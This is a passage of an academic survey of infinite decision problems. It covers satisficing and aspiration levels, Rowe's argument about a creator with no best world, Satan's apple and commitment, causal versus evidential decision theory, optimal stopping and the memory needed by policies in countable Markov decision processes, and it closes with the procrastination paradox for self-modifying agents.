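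How much an agent can lose by settling for a good enough option depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If option n is worth 1 − 1/n, an agent that accepts any option worth at least 0.999 gives up less than 0.001, because every option is worth less than 1. If utility has no ceiling, an agent that accepts any option worth at least 1,000 could give up any amount.

Even where a best threshold exists, finding it leads to what Thorstad calls the regress problem. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Before choosing an amount, you might choose a method for deciding on it, and before that, you might consider how to choose between methods, and so on. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by satisficing, meaning that at some point a person should stop deliberating and act. Thorstad replies that satisficing can't end it, because a satisficer needs an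 aspiration level, an order in which to examine the options and a rule for adjusting the level, and people can deliberate about each of these too. *We Are Optimizers* makes the same point and adds that people usually stop the regress without thinking. For example, someone dressing for a party chooses among the shoes they own and never considers whether that is the right set to choose from.

Thorstad's own solution is to assess each level separately: the act, the way the agent decided on it, and how the agent came to decide in that way. At every level the standard is to do what is best. The hotel guest may have searched in the best way available to her, given the value of her time, and still have booked a worse room than one she rejected. Thorstad would say that her booking was irrational even though her method was rational. He also thinks that people face only the first few levels, because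 each further round of deliberation takes more effort and achieves less, so at some point it is best not to deliberate about the next level.

This gives clear answers for the seller who pays $500 a day. There is a best acceptance price, and a point beyond which calculating it more exactly isn't worth the trouble. The number-naming problem has no such costs. Separating the levels shows only that there is no best number, no best aspiration level, and no best rule for setting aspiration levels, since any rule could be improved by adding one to its result. Thorstad mentions in a note that one could exempt such cases from the demand to do what is best, or keep the demand and accept that nothing meets it. His theory is compatible with both.

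The difficulty is smaller when the agent's aim contains a threshold. Tenenbaum describes Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment she could sing for one more second before going out to train, and one second will make no noticeable difference to her fitness. But if she always reasons this way, she never trains. There is no greatest amount of singing that still leaves her ready for the race, or at least none she could identify. Tenenbaum concludes that Mary can't be maximizing, even in principle. She succeeds if she trains enough and sings enough, and this would be true even if she could calculate perfectly and without effort.

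Mary's thresholds are vague but not arbitrary. She wants to run a marathon, which takes a certain amount of training but not ten times that amount. Tucker's threshold of being well off is similarly not arbitrary, if there is a point at which a person's life is going well. Satisficing is well justified for agents with aims like these. The agent in the number-naming problem wants each further unit of utility as much as the last, so no amount is enough for its purpose. We could give it a different purpose, but that would change the problem.

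### Jove's standard and Thor's

The debate about how God could choose a world to create if there is no best one is largely about how good a world must be for its creator to accept it. Jove let a random device choose among the acceptable worlds. His aspiration level was bare acceptability, so he was ready to accept world 1, the least good of them. Rowe replied that Thor is the better creator because he would accept nothing below world 888.

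Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder support their view that Juno's luckier draw doesn't make her better than Jove by comparing two drunk drivers, one of whom kills a child while the other happens to get home safely. Even if the first driver did a wrong that the second did not, they argue, he isn't a worse person for it. The same defence would protect any satisficer whose standard was sound but whose result turned out low. It doesn't answer Rowe, however, because Thor and Jove have different standards, and a standard isn't a matter of luck in the way a random draw is.

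Rowe's side can also appeal to ordinary cases. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder admit that we would think better of a mother who chose her son's school on its merits than of one who chose it at random. They answer that Jove's position is different, because someone who keeps comparing worlds will never finish. Picking at random looks careless when comparison would have led to a best option or at least a short list, as it would for a parent comparing six schools. It looks less careless when comparison would produce neither.

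The creator who discards the worse half of the acceptable worlds before using the device, and then has the same reason to do it again, is called Jac. In effect he is trying to raise Jove's minimum. He could let the device decide how many times to halve the list, but then he would have an equally good reason to multiply that number by another random number, and so on without end. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder conclude that Jac's reasoning leads towards creating nothing at all. (An endless list has no midpoint, so Jac would really have to discard a fixed number of worlds, say the first thousand, but the argument is the same.)

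Jac's predicament is a simple case of the threshold regress, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it. Jac doesn't have to keep discarding worlds. He could discard a thousand, stop for no particular reason, and draw from the rest. Jove also stops for no particular reason, but Jac would have guaranteed a better minimum. Whether this would make Jac a better creator is the point in dispute. In *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, Kraay (2005) examined three published replies to Rowe, including the one about Jove, and found none decisive, though he thought Rowe's argument needed more defence than Rowe had given it. *Why an unsurpassable being cannot create a surpassable world* (2005) argues that Jove could be surpassed, whether or not he picks at random.

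Much of the dispute is about perfection, which an ordinary agent doesn't claim. Rowe's principle, that a creator who could have made a better world could have been surpassed, is a serious problem for a being that is supposed to be unsurpassable. Suppose one trustee will end a charitable trust when it can feed a hundred thousand people, and another will wait until it can feed a million. If we ignore the hunger in the meantime, Rowe's principle suggests that the second is the better trustee, and that a third who waits for two million is better still. The first trustee can accept this ranking without admitting wrongdoing. But if the principle becomes a rule of conduct, nobody may adopt a standard when a higher one is available. Since a higher one is always available, the rule forbids every standard, and a trustee who waited for a permitted one would never feed anyone.

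The principle behind the defence of Jove is more lenient. An agent who chooses an acceptable option is no worse for having passed over a better one, provided that there was no best. Both trustees are then blameless, but so is one who ends the trust when it can feed ten people, if feeding ten is acceptable. This makes it important to decide where acceptability begins. In Jove's case, the line falls between worlds where every life is worth living and worlds where some are not, which is a difference in kind. The trustee's options differ only in how many people are fed, so the line has to come from the purpose of the trust. If the donor asked for an end to hunger in one district, the trustee knows when to stop. If the donor asked for as much good as possible, the trustee has to choose a stopping point.

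## Endless sequences of offers and the power to commit

A trustee who has chosen a stopping point still has to stop when it arrives. Another year of growth will look as attractive as ever, and the trustee can change the plan. The player in the number-naming problem doesn't face this difficulty because that player chooses only once. An agent that receives offers one after another can improve its position at every step and still finish worse off than if it had refused them all.

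### Satan's apple, decided all at once

In Arntzenius and colleagues' main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may eat whichever pieces she likes. If she eats finitely many, there is no penalty, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying in the Garden and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

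Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the case. Piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion lowers her total by 10. Taking the first n pieces is therefore worth 1 − 1/2^n, or about 0.999 for ten pieces. Taking none is worth 0, and taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan advises Eve to think about piece 1 by itself. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, piece 1 gives her more apple and she still stays in the Garden. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have the extra apple. So she does better with piece 1 whatever she does about the others. Satan then makes the same argument about every other piece. Eve agrees each time, takes every piece and has to leave the Garden.

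Suppose Eve has to choose her whole set of pieces at once. Adding piece 1 improves any set that lacks it, but Satan is wrong to infer that a rational choice must include piece 1. The same inference would put every piece in the set, and Eve would rather have no apple than all of it. The inference worked for the party guest's green trousers only because some outfit was best. Eve has no best set, because she can improve any finite set by adding a piece and any infinite set by cutting it down to a finite one. Since every set can be improved, it is no special objection to a set without piece 1 that she could improve it.

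Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that, in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to take the dominant option in each part of a larger choice. Eve should compare whole sets of pieces. The value of a finite set can't exceed 1, so she can do very well by taking the first twenty pieces, whose total value is within a millionth of 1.

### One piece at a time

In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one at a time, at shorter and shorter intervals, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. What Eve should do depends partly on whether she can bind herself, which means fixing her future choices in advance with no way to revise them. If she can, she is again choosing a whole set. There is no best plan for her to bind herself to, but there are many excellent ones.

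If Eve can't bind herself, her choice should depend on what she expects it to cause. If she is sure that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse, because 0 is better than −9. But if she is sure at every offer that her present choice has no effect on her later ones, she can treat those later choices as fixed. Whatever they are, she does better by taking the piece in front of her. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take each piece, and so to get herself expelled.

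Resolving at the start to take the first million pieces and then stop does not help Eve if she remains free to abandon the resolution. A resolution that she can revise helps only if it changes what she later does, and by assumption nothing she does now has that effect. When Satan offers her piece 1,000,001, she has a reason to take it, because one more piece gives her a little more apple and, as far as she can tell, makes no difference to what she will do afterwards. If she takes it, she will have the same reason to take piece 1,000,002.

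Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite series of advisers, one for each piece. The advisers sit in separate cubicles, decide at the same time and care only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows that the other decisions don't depend on this one, so the best advice about piece 37 is to take it. The same is true for every other adviser. Together they get Eve expelled, but it is hard to say which of them made a mistake, since each gave her the best possible advice about one piece.

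Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from this that an agent who cannot bind itself may come to ruin without being irrational. Philosophers already knew that binding could help people who expect their values to change for the worse. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to make him want to steer towards them. Eve also needs a way to bind herself, even though her values never change and she never reasons badly.

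Resolutions can work better when the agent has no reason to break them. In another of their examples, a player must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize for saying "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so the player is indifferent each time and might say "0" for ever. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if the player could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start to keep saying "1", failing to form it was irrational. An intention can settle a choice between two answers the player likes equally, but Eve's resolution is harder to keep because she would gain a small but definite amount each time she broke it.

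### How reliable a commitment must be

Eve's ability to bind herself also has to be extraordinarily reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues. Suppose Eve commits herself to refusing every piece from now on, but at each offer there is an independent one in ten million chance that she slips and takes the piece. Any finite number of slips would do no harm, but with probability 1 she will slip infinitely often and so lose the Garden.

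Her chance of getting through the next N offers without slipping is 0.9999999^N. For ten million offers this is about 37 per cent, and for a hundred million it is less than 0.005 per cent. As N grows, the chance falls towards zero, so she is certain to slip eventually. After that slip, and after every later one, she still has infinitely many offers ahead of her and the same chance of slipping at each, so she is certain to slip again.

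Lowering Eve's chance of slipping to a smaller fixed value, such as one in a trillion per offer, only delays her expulsion. To avoid it, she needs the chances to shrink quickly enough that they add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at one in ten million and halves with each offer, the total is two in ten million, so she will probably never slip. If it falls more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting value and so on, the total is infinite and she is still certain to be expelled.

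This matters for any proposal to solve such problems through commitment. A person who keeps nearly every promise, or a machine that malfunctions once in ten million operations, is very reliable by ordinary standards, but not reliable enough for an endless sequence of independent trials.

### Days in Hell and burned banknotes

The other puzzles lead to ruin in slightly different ways. In Trumped, Donald arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he leaves Hell, God offers him two further days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening and Donald always accepts, so he never reaches Heaven, even though he is always owed more days there than he has spent in Hell.

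If Donald stops after n deals, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. Counting a day in Heaven as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, his total is n. Unlike the values of Eve's finite plans, these totals have no upper bound. If he never stops, he spends every day in Hell, and each counts as −1.

In Rouble trouble, Donald gains nine roubles with each offer he accepts from the bank but ends up with none, having burned every note he received. Arntzenius and colleagues think he makes the same mistake here as in Trumped, which is to evaluate each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. The bank's first offer is worth nine roubles if he accepts nothing else, but it is worth nothing if he will accept infinitely many later offers, because he will burn those nine roubles too. They also think the description of Trumped is incomplete,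 since it leaves open whether God would return with another deal after a refusal and whether Donald knows what is coming. Eve's predicament is worse because she does consider her later choices, and taking the piece is still better whatever they are.

*An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, by Barrett and Arntzenius, sets out an earlier version with banknotes, which García Fronti (2008) gives in a simple form in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*. A bank has an endless stack of numbered $1 bills. At each exchange, the agent can take one bill from the top, or take three and give back the lowest-numbered bill it holds. After n exchanges, an agent that always takes three has $2n, while an agent that always takes one has $n. But after infinitely many exchanges, the agent that always took three has given back every bill and has nothing, while the agent that always took one has the entire stack.

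Unlike Satan's apple, this puzzle has a best plan. Taking one bill each time yields every bill in the stack, and no plan can yield more. So an agent that judges each step by its immediate profit can end up ruined even when a best plan exists. Barrett and Arntzenius add that the agent doesn't know how many exchanges there will be, which makes the choice harder. Taking three bills each time is right for any finite number of exchanges but wrong if they never end.

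According to García Fronti, Machina objected to the puzzle because he thought the state after infinitely many exchanges was undefined, and Pulier because he thought the infinite sum of the agent's gains was undefined. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both had misunderstood how the puzzle works. As García Fronti explains their reply, the result doesn't depend on adding up the gains, because we can follow each bill separately. Each bill moves to the agent, then moves back and stays there. This tells us where every bill is at the end, provided that a bill nobody touches stays where it is.

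### Judging the sequence as a whole

Many people will feel that Eve must have done something irrational. One could say that her pattern of choices was irrational even though each choice was rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms on patterns of choices because such norms could not motivate anyone. Eve never decides on the pattern; she decides about piece 1, then about piece 2, and so on. If each of those decisions is beyond criticism, then in their view there is nothing left to criticise.

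This is a good objection to a norm used only to judge the agent afterwards, but it is weaker against theories on which a plan gives the agent a reason at the time of action. Meacham mentions Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as philosophers with such theories. If Eve has planned to stop at a million pieces, they can say that she ought to refuse piece 1,000,001 because refusing it is part of her plan. This advice concerns one decision, and she can follow it. But it requires her to refuse a piece that she is certain would leave her better off, given everything else she will do.

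Evidential decision theory offers a different solution. It evaluates an act by how good the agent should expect things to be, given that it has performed the act. Causal decision theory, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept, evaluates an act only by what it would cause. If adviser 37 believes that the advisers all think alike, refusing piece 37 is evidence that the others will refuse theirs. An evidential decision theorist counts this as a reason to refuse, but a causal decision theorist does not, because the refusal doesn't influence the other advisers.

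The evidential advice depends on that belief in similarity. Meacham stipulates that Eve regards her choices as independent in both senses, so taking one piece is no evidence about whether she will take the others. In that case, evidential decision theorists also take every piece. Where the similarity holds, an Eve who follows the evidential advice stays in the Garden, but she may get no apple. If taking piece 1 is strong evidence that she will take them all, and refusing it is strong evidence that she will refuse them all, she refuses and ends up with 0. That is far better than −9, but much less than she could have had by stopping after twenty pieces.

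### Meacham's objection to excusing the unbound

Meacham argues against the claim that Eve's ruin reflects badly only on her inability to bind herself. That claim relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

An agent that can bind itself, in this sense, has extra options. It can choose an act now that leads directly to where a given plan would have led. Meacham distinguishes this from willpower, the ability to make a plan and stick to it. Willpower alone wouldn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory at every step, because keeping to a plan to stop would mean departing from the theory when the next piece arrived.

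Meacham argues that the Binding Principle has surprising consequences elsewhere. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which always contains a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can't change what the predictor has already done. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually end up much richer, which they count in favour of their theory.

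Causal decision theorists reply with cases in which evidential decision theorists do badly. In one, an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A correct bet on the Yankees wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, while a correct bet on the Red Sox wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Evidential decision theorists bet on the Red Sox after either announcement, because they would then win $2 instead of $1, or lose $1 instead of $2. They can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. Causal decision theorists ignore the announcements, bet on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

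An evidential decision theorist who could bind themselves in advance would commit to backing the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so by the Binding Principle their losses do not count against evidential decision theory. The principle does not help causal decision theory in the same way in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, because no commitment the agent makes can affect the prediction. So the principle that was supposed to protect causal decision theory from Satan's apple removes one of its main defences against its chief rival, evidential decision theory.

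In other disputes, the Binding Principle helps causal decision theory, but suspiciously easily. Meacham describes a version of Death in Damascus in which the man is in the desert, an hour from either city, five hours before nightfall. Each time he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, before he has to run for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go, so under the Binding Principle his wasted afternoon doesn't count against the theory he was following.

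Meacham rejects the principle because a choice with binding available is a different choice from one without it. If someone objects that causal decision theorists lose the Garden, the reply that they would have kept it by binding themselves is about another situation. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to ignorant agents on the ground that omniscient agents would avoid the bad outcome. The excuse would be fair if no theory could save an Eve who cannot bind herself, but some can. Meacham's example is "cohesive decision theory", on which an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset, given its initial beliefs and aims.

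The objection succeeds against the Binding Principle as a general rule. It is less clear that cohesive decision theory is the better alternative, and Meacham admits that it also has odd results. For example, an alcoholic who enjoys the company at the local bar would have liked to commit to going there and not drinking. The theory therefore recommends going, even if the alcoholic expects to start drinking on arrival.

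It also gives Eve only limited protection. There is no best plan she could have bound herself to, so Meacham lets decision theory satisfice by permitting any act close enough to the ceiling. But every piece belongs to some plan that is close enough, such as taking that piece, all the earlier ones and the next twenty. Eve may therefore stop at some point, but the theory never requires her to. Meacham notes that the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen are stricter, since they oblige her to stop if she has planned to.

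### Discontinuity at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace such cases to what they call discontinuity at infinity, a jump like the one in the waiting problem. There is a sound argument for each choice in a series, but the value drops sharply at the limit. For Eve, taking one, two or three pieces is worth 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, and the value rises towards 1 as the finite number of pieces grows. The limit of these plans is to take every piece, which is worth −9.

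Bartha and colleagues compare Eve's case with intransitive preferences, such as Fred's among his three meals, which lead back to the start after three steps. Eve prefers taking one piece to taking them all, two pieces to one, three to two and so on, and this endless series of improvements leads back towards taking them all. Yet each of her plans has an ordinary numerical value, and her preferences among them are transitive. They conclude that if neither binding herself nor reflecting on her future choices can save her, money-pump arguments are invalid, because she can be exploited without any evident flaw in her preferences.

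Suppose Eve's first refusal ends the offers, so that she can always stop safely. Reflection might then rescue her, because whether she should take piece 1 depends on how likely she thinks she is to go on for ever. With Meacham's numbers, she should take it if that probability is below about 5 per cent and refuse it if the probability is above 10 per cent. By piece 10 there is so little apple left to gain that a one-in-5,000 chance of going on for ever is enough reason to stop.

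But what she decides also changes what she should expect of herself. If she expects to stop later, she has a reason to take this piece, but the same reasoning applies to later pieces and makes her less likely to stop. If she expects never to stop, she has a reason to stop now. Philosophers call the study of this feedback deliberative dynamics. In the model that Bartha and colleagues examine, Eve adjusts her probabilities step by step, and they settle only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it on reaching it.

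In one such settled state, Eve takes nine pieces and refuses the tenth, which keeps her in the Garden. But she could do better by taking the tenth and refusing the eleventh. She stays certain that she will refuse the tenth only because the model never revises a probability that has reached 0 or 1. So the model describes a stable state of mind without giving Eve a good reason to be in it.

### Later responses

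Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, treats patterns like Eve's as a fault when they appear in judgements about which outcomes are better. If a person added to the world has a life that is bad at every moment, shortening that life from 80 years to 40, to 20 and so on makes each outcome better than the one before, and the series approaches a world without the person. If that world were worse than the one with the 80-year life, the improvements would lead to something worse than their starting point, and no outcome would be best. Kowalczyk concludes that leaving the bad life out must be better.

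That is persuasive for the bad life, since an ever shorter life does come closer to no life at all. It is less persuasive for Eve, because although her finite plans come ever closer to taking everything in terms of how much apple she eats, she stays in the Garden in all of them, so they come no closer in the respect that matters most to her. Kowalczyk accepts that the appeal of such principles depends on how we measure closeness.

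In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory against the charge that it leads Eve to a loss she could foresee and avoid. Every sequence of choices open to her is worse than some other. If that made a sequence irrational, they would all be irrational, and no theory could give her good advice. A critic might count only losses that leave Eve worse off than when she started, but Bales sees no reason to treat her starting point as special. This answers a critic who demands the best sequence, but not one who cares about the size of the shortfall, which is less than 0.001 if Eve takes ten pieces and 10 if she takes them all.

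The philosopher Alexander Pruss would exclude many such cases because he holds that nothing can have infinitely many causes, a view called causal finitism. He counts paradoxical games with infinitely many players as evidence for it. If the view is correct, Satan could never set up his game, because Eve's expulsion would have infinitely many causes, one for each piece of apple she took. Excluding the game for this reason is more principled than banning infinite decisions merely because they cause trouble. But causal finitism doesn't obviously exclude Trumped. Donald gets another offer every evening and could stay in Hell for ever, yet each day there results from the finitely many deals he has accepted so far.

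## Problems in which waiting always pays a little more

Every evening Donald can take another deal or stop, and the owner of the everlasting wine has a similar choice every day. Statisticians have studied choices of this form since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald asked how long an experimenter should keep collecting data before accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The resulting theory shows how close an agent can get to an upper limit on its payoff that it can't reach, and how complicated a plan it needs to get that close.

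### Stopping problems and decision processes

*Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem as a series of observations and a list of payoffs, one for stopping after each observation and one for never stopping. In one example, an agent watches tosses of a fair coin and can stop at any time, receiving the proportion of heads so far. If the first toss is heads, it should stop at once, because no proportion can exceed 1. An agent that never stops receives 1/2, the number the proportion approaches as the tosses go on. In the waiting problem, the payoffs for stopping approach 1, but the payoff for never stopping is 0.

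Many stopping problems have a best rule. A house seller who pays for each day on the market usually does best to accept the first offer above a certain price. At that price, the average improvement from seeing one more offer equals its cost. For the seller who paid $500 a day, that price was $190,000. One offer in ten beats it, by $5,000 on average, so the average improvement from one more offer is $500.

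*House-Hunting Without Second Moments* (Ferguson and Klass, 2010) shows that even this result has limits. If enormous offers are likely enough to give the offers infinite variance, some stopping rules have both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Such a rule has no expected payoff, so the seller can't use expected payoffs to compare it with the usual rule. Ferguson and Klass show that the usual rule is still best if the seller instead compares average results over many repetitions.

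A Markov decision process is a more general model in which an agent moves through a set of states. In each state, the agent's decision determines its immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies the agent's decision after every possible history. The value of a state is the supremum of what the available policies can achieve from there, and a policy is ε-optimal if it comes within ε of that value.

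*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) gives an example close to the waiting problem. An agent climbs an endless ladder and can step off at any rung. Its chance of reaching a target after stepping off increases with the height of the rung and approaches 1. But it has to step off at some point, so no policy reaches the target with certainty.

### Coming within a chosen margin

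Acting at step t in the waiting problem yields 1 − 1/t, which is 1/t below the upper limit of 1, so every step t ≥ 1/ε is ε-optimal. For example, an agent willing to give up 0.01 can act at step 100 or later. No step or lottery over steps is optimal.

The margin ε works like an aspiration level, except that ε is itself the most the agent can lose. As with aspiration levels, there is no best margin.

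A plan to act at step 100 also requires the agent to know when it has reached that step. Suppose it has no clock or memory and every step looks the same to it. If it doesn't randomize, it must either act at once or never act, and both are worth 0. If it acts with probability 1/100 at each step, its expected payoff is about 0.95, and with probability 1/1,000 it is about 0.99. Randomizing can replace a clock in this problem, but not in some of the problems below.

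### Rewards that cancel the discount

Economists and engineers often multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. Discounting gives the original waiting problem a best step, but it doesn't do this for every problem, because rewards can also grow with delay. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972) describes a problem in which the growth exactly cancels the discount.

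The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state s, the agent can move to state s + 1 and receive nothing, or stop and collect (1 − 1/s)/γ^s. (Hordijk and Tijms write the rewards as negative costs and call the discount factor α.) An agent that starts in state 1 needs s − 1 moves to reach state s, so the discount multiplies the reward there by γ^(s−1). This gives (1 − 1/s)/γ, the payoff from the waiting problem divided by the constant γ.

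If γ is 0.9, the ceiling from state 1 is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Stopping in state 10 gives a reward of about 2.58, which is worth exactly 1 at the start. Stopping in state 100 gives a reward of about 37,000, which is worth 1.1. The agent can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling by going further before it stops, but it gets nothing if it never stops.

Hordijk and Tijms prove that no other kind of rule does better. Even if a rule uses chance, the agent's probabilities of stopping in the different states add up to at most 1. Since the discounted reward in every state is below the ceiling, the expected total reward is below it too.

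Cyrus Derman had earlier described a problem with unlimited rewards in which no rule that avoids randomizing and depends only on the current state is optimal. But Hordijk and Tijms point out that a randomizing rule has an infinite expected reward in Derman's problem, so it counts as optimal. In their own problem, all the values are finite and no rule of any kind is optimal.

Even a problem with only three states can lack an optimal policy. *Convergent Dynamic Programming* gives an example from Hordijk (1975) in which the agent starts in state 1 and chooses the probability a of moving to state 2, which pays 1, and the probability b of moving to state 3, which pays 2. Either move ends the process after the agent collects its reward. Otherwise the agent stays in state 1 and chooses again. The only restriction, apart from the usual ones on probabilities, is that b can't exceed the square root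 of a.

This problem has few states but infinitely many possible decisions. If the agent makes the same decision every time, its expected reward is (a + 2b)/(a + b). With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, this is about 1.91. With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, it is about 1.99, but the agent usually waits much longer. The expected reward approaches 2 as a shrinks, but if a is 0 then b must be 0 too, so the agent stays in state 1 forever and gets nothing.

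### Rules that depend only on the current state

An agent that accepts an ε-optimal policy will usually want a simple one. The simplest are stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, not on the date or past events. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, reports David Blackwell's result that in problems with countably many states and no negative rewards, if any policy is optimal, some stationary policy is too. Hordijk extends this to problems with both positive and negative rewards, provided that their expected total size is finite under every policy.

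When no policy is optimal, a stationary policy can fall short by a fixed amount. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, sets out an example that Blackwell published in 1967. At stage n, the agent can cash in for 2^n − 1 dollars or take a gamble that is equally likely to move it to stage n + 1 or leave it with nothing. At stage 3, cashing in pays $7. Gambling once and then cashing in gives an even chance of $15, worth $7.50 on average. Gambling twice before cashing in raises the average to $7.75, and more gambles bring it closer and closer to $8.

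An agent that remembers where it started can choose how many times to gamble and come as close to the ceiling as it likes. Under a stationary policy, the agent follows the same rule at a given stage wherever it began. If the rule is to cash in at stage 10, an agent that starts there receives $1,023, which is $1 less than the ceiling of $1,024. If the agent never cashes in at any stage, it gets nothing. So no stationary policy without randomization comes within 50 cents of the ceiling from every starting stage.

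The result is better if we measure the loss as a percentage. Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved that in problems with countably many states, finite values and no negative rewards, for any percentage below 100, such as 99, there is a stationary policy that achieves at least that percentage of the value from every state. In Blackwell's example, an agent that gambles until stage 7 and cashes in from then on loses less than 1 per cent of the value wherever it starts.

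The same approach works in the discounted problem. Stopping in the first state numbered 100 or higher loses at most 1 per cent of the ceiling from any starting state. But if γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in state 100, that 1 per cent is about 376 units. Whether this policy is close enough depends on whether the agent cares about the percentage lost or the amount lost.

Kiefer and colleagues explain why simple policies can do so well when the goal is to reach a target. Any policy that comes close to the value from a given starting state gets nearly all of its chance of success from reaching the target within some finite number of steps. If each state leads to only finitely many others, the agent can visit only finitely many states in that time, and a finite problem of this kind has an optimal stationary policy.

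This argument gives a separate policy for each starting state. Ornstein combined them by going through the states one at a time and fixing the agent's decisions wherever the current policy does well. Each round can lose some value, but he halved the allowed loss each time, so the total stays within the chosen margin.

### Goals that require memory

Some goals have no final step. A delivery robot, for example, might need to keep returning to its base forever. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) studies goals of this kind, in which the agent must visit certain states infinitely often.

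In one example, the agent starts at home and chooses among routes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Route i has a 1/2^i chance of leading into a trap the agent can never leave, and otherwise brings it home to choose again. The agent's goal is to return home infinitely often. Every route carries some risk, so no policy succeeds with certainty.

An agent that takes route 8, then route 9, then route 10 and so on has a total risk of at most 1/256 + 1/512 + 1/1,024 + ..., which adds up to 1/128. It therefore has a more than 99 per cent chance of success, and can raise it further by starting with a higher-numbered route. The same pattern saved Eve when her chance of slipping halved with each offer.

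An agent with finite memory, however large, is certain to fail, although the value of the problem is 1. It has only finitely many ways of choosing a route, even if it chooses at random, so one of them carries the smallest risk. Its chance of falling into the trap is at least that large on every trip, so over endless trips it is certain to fall in.

The agent needs only a simple form of unlimited memory, a counter of the steps it has taken. Each round trip takes two steps, so the agent can use the counter to work out which route is next. In 1979, T. P. Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough to come close to the value when the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues proved that it isn't by constructing a problem with value 1 in which every policy that uses only the current state and a step counter has no chance of success.

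That problem consists of an endless series of stages. In each stage the agent can try to reach a target, but every attempt risks permanent failure. One success in a stage is enough, so the agent should keep trying until it succeeds and then stop until the next stage. It can't work out from a step counter whether it has already succeeded, but it can record this in one extra bit of memory. Kiefer and colleagues also proved that a step counter and one bit are always enough for an ε-optimal policy when the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often.

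*Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a much wider class of goals. Each state has one of finitely many numbers, called colours, and the agent succeeds if the highest colour it sees infinitely often is even. For the robot, a delivery might have colour 2, a breakdown colour 3 and everything else colour 1. The robot then succeeds if it makes infinitely many deliveries and breaks down only finitely often. A step counter and one bit are enough for any number of colours, so the agent needs no extra memory to keep track of which even colour it is aiming for.

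Other goals require more memory. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2021) considers an agent that wants to keep its long-run average reward from falling below zero. In the paper's example, chance repeatedly selects one of several branches, and the agent later has to make the matching choice. The number of branches grows without limit, so any fixed amount of memory eventually becomes too small, even with a step counter. The agent also needs a running total of its rewards.

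If an agent wants to reach a point after which it avoids certain states forever, a step counter is enough memory when it faces chance but no opponent. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes that against an opponent the agent can need unlimited memory beyond the counter.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put something off forever even when it has a best option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers found such a case while studying how an agent could rewrite its own program and still rely on the new version. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call it the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

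An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button itself or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same program. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so doing nothing now does no harm. The agent reaches the same conclusion at every step and never presses the button.

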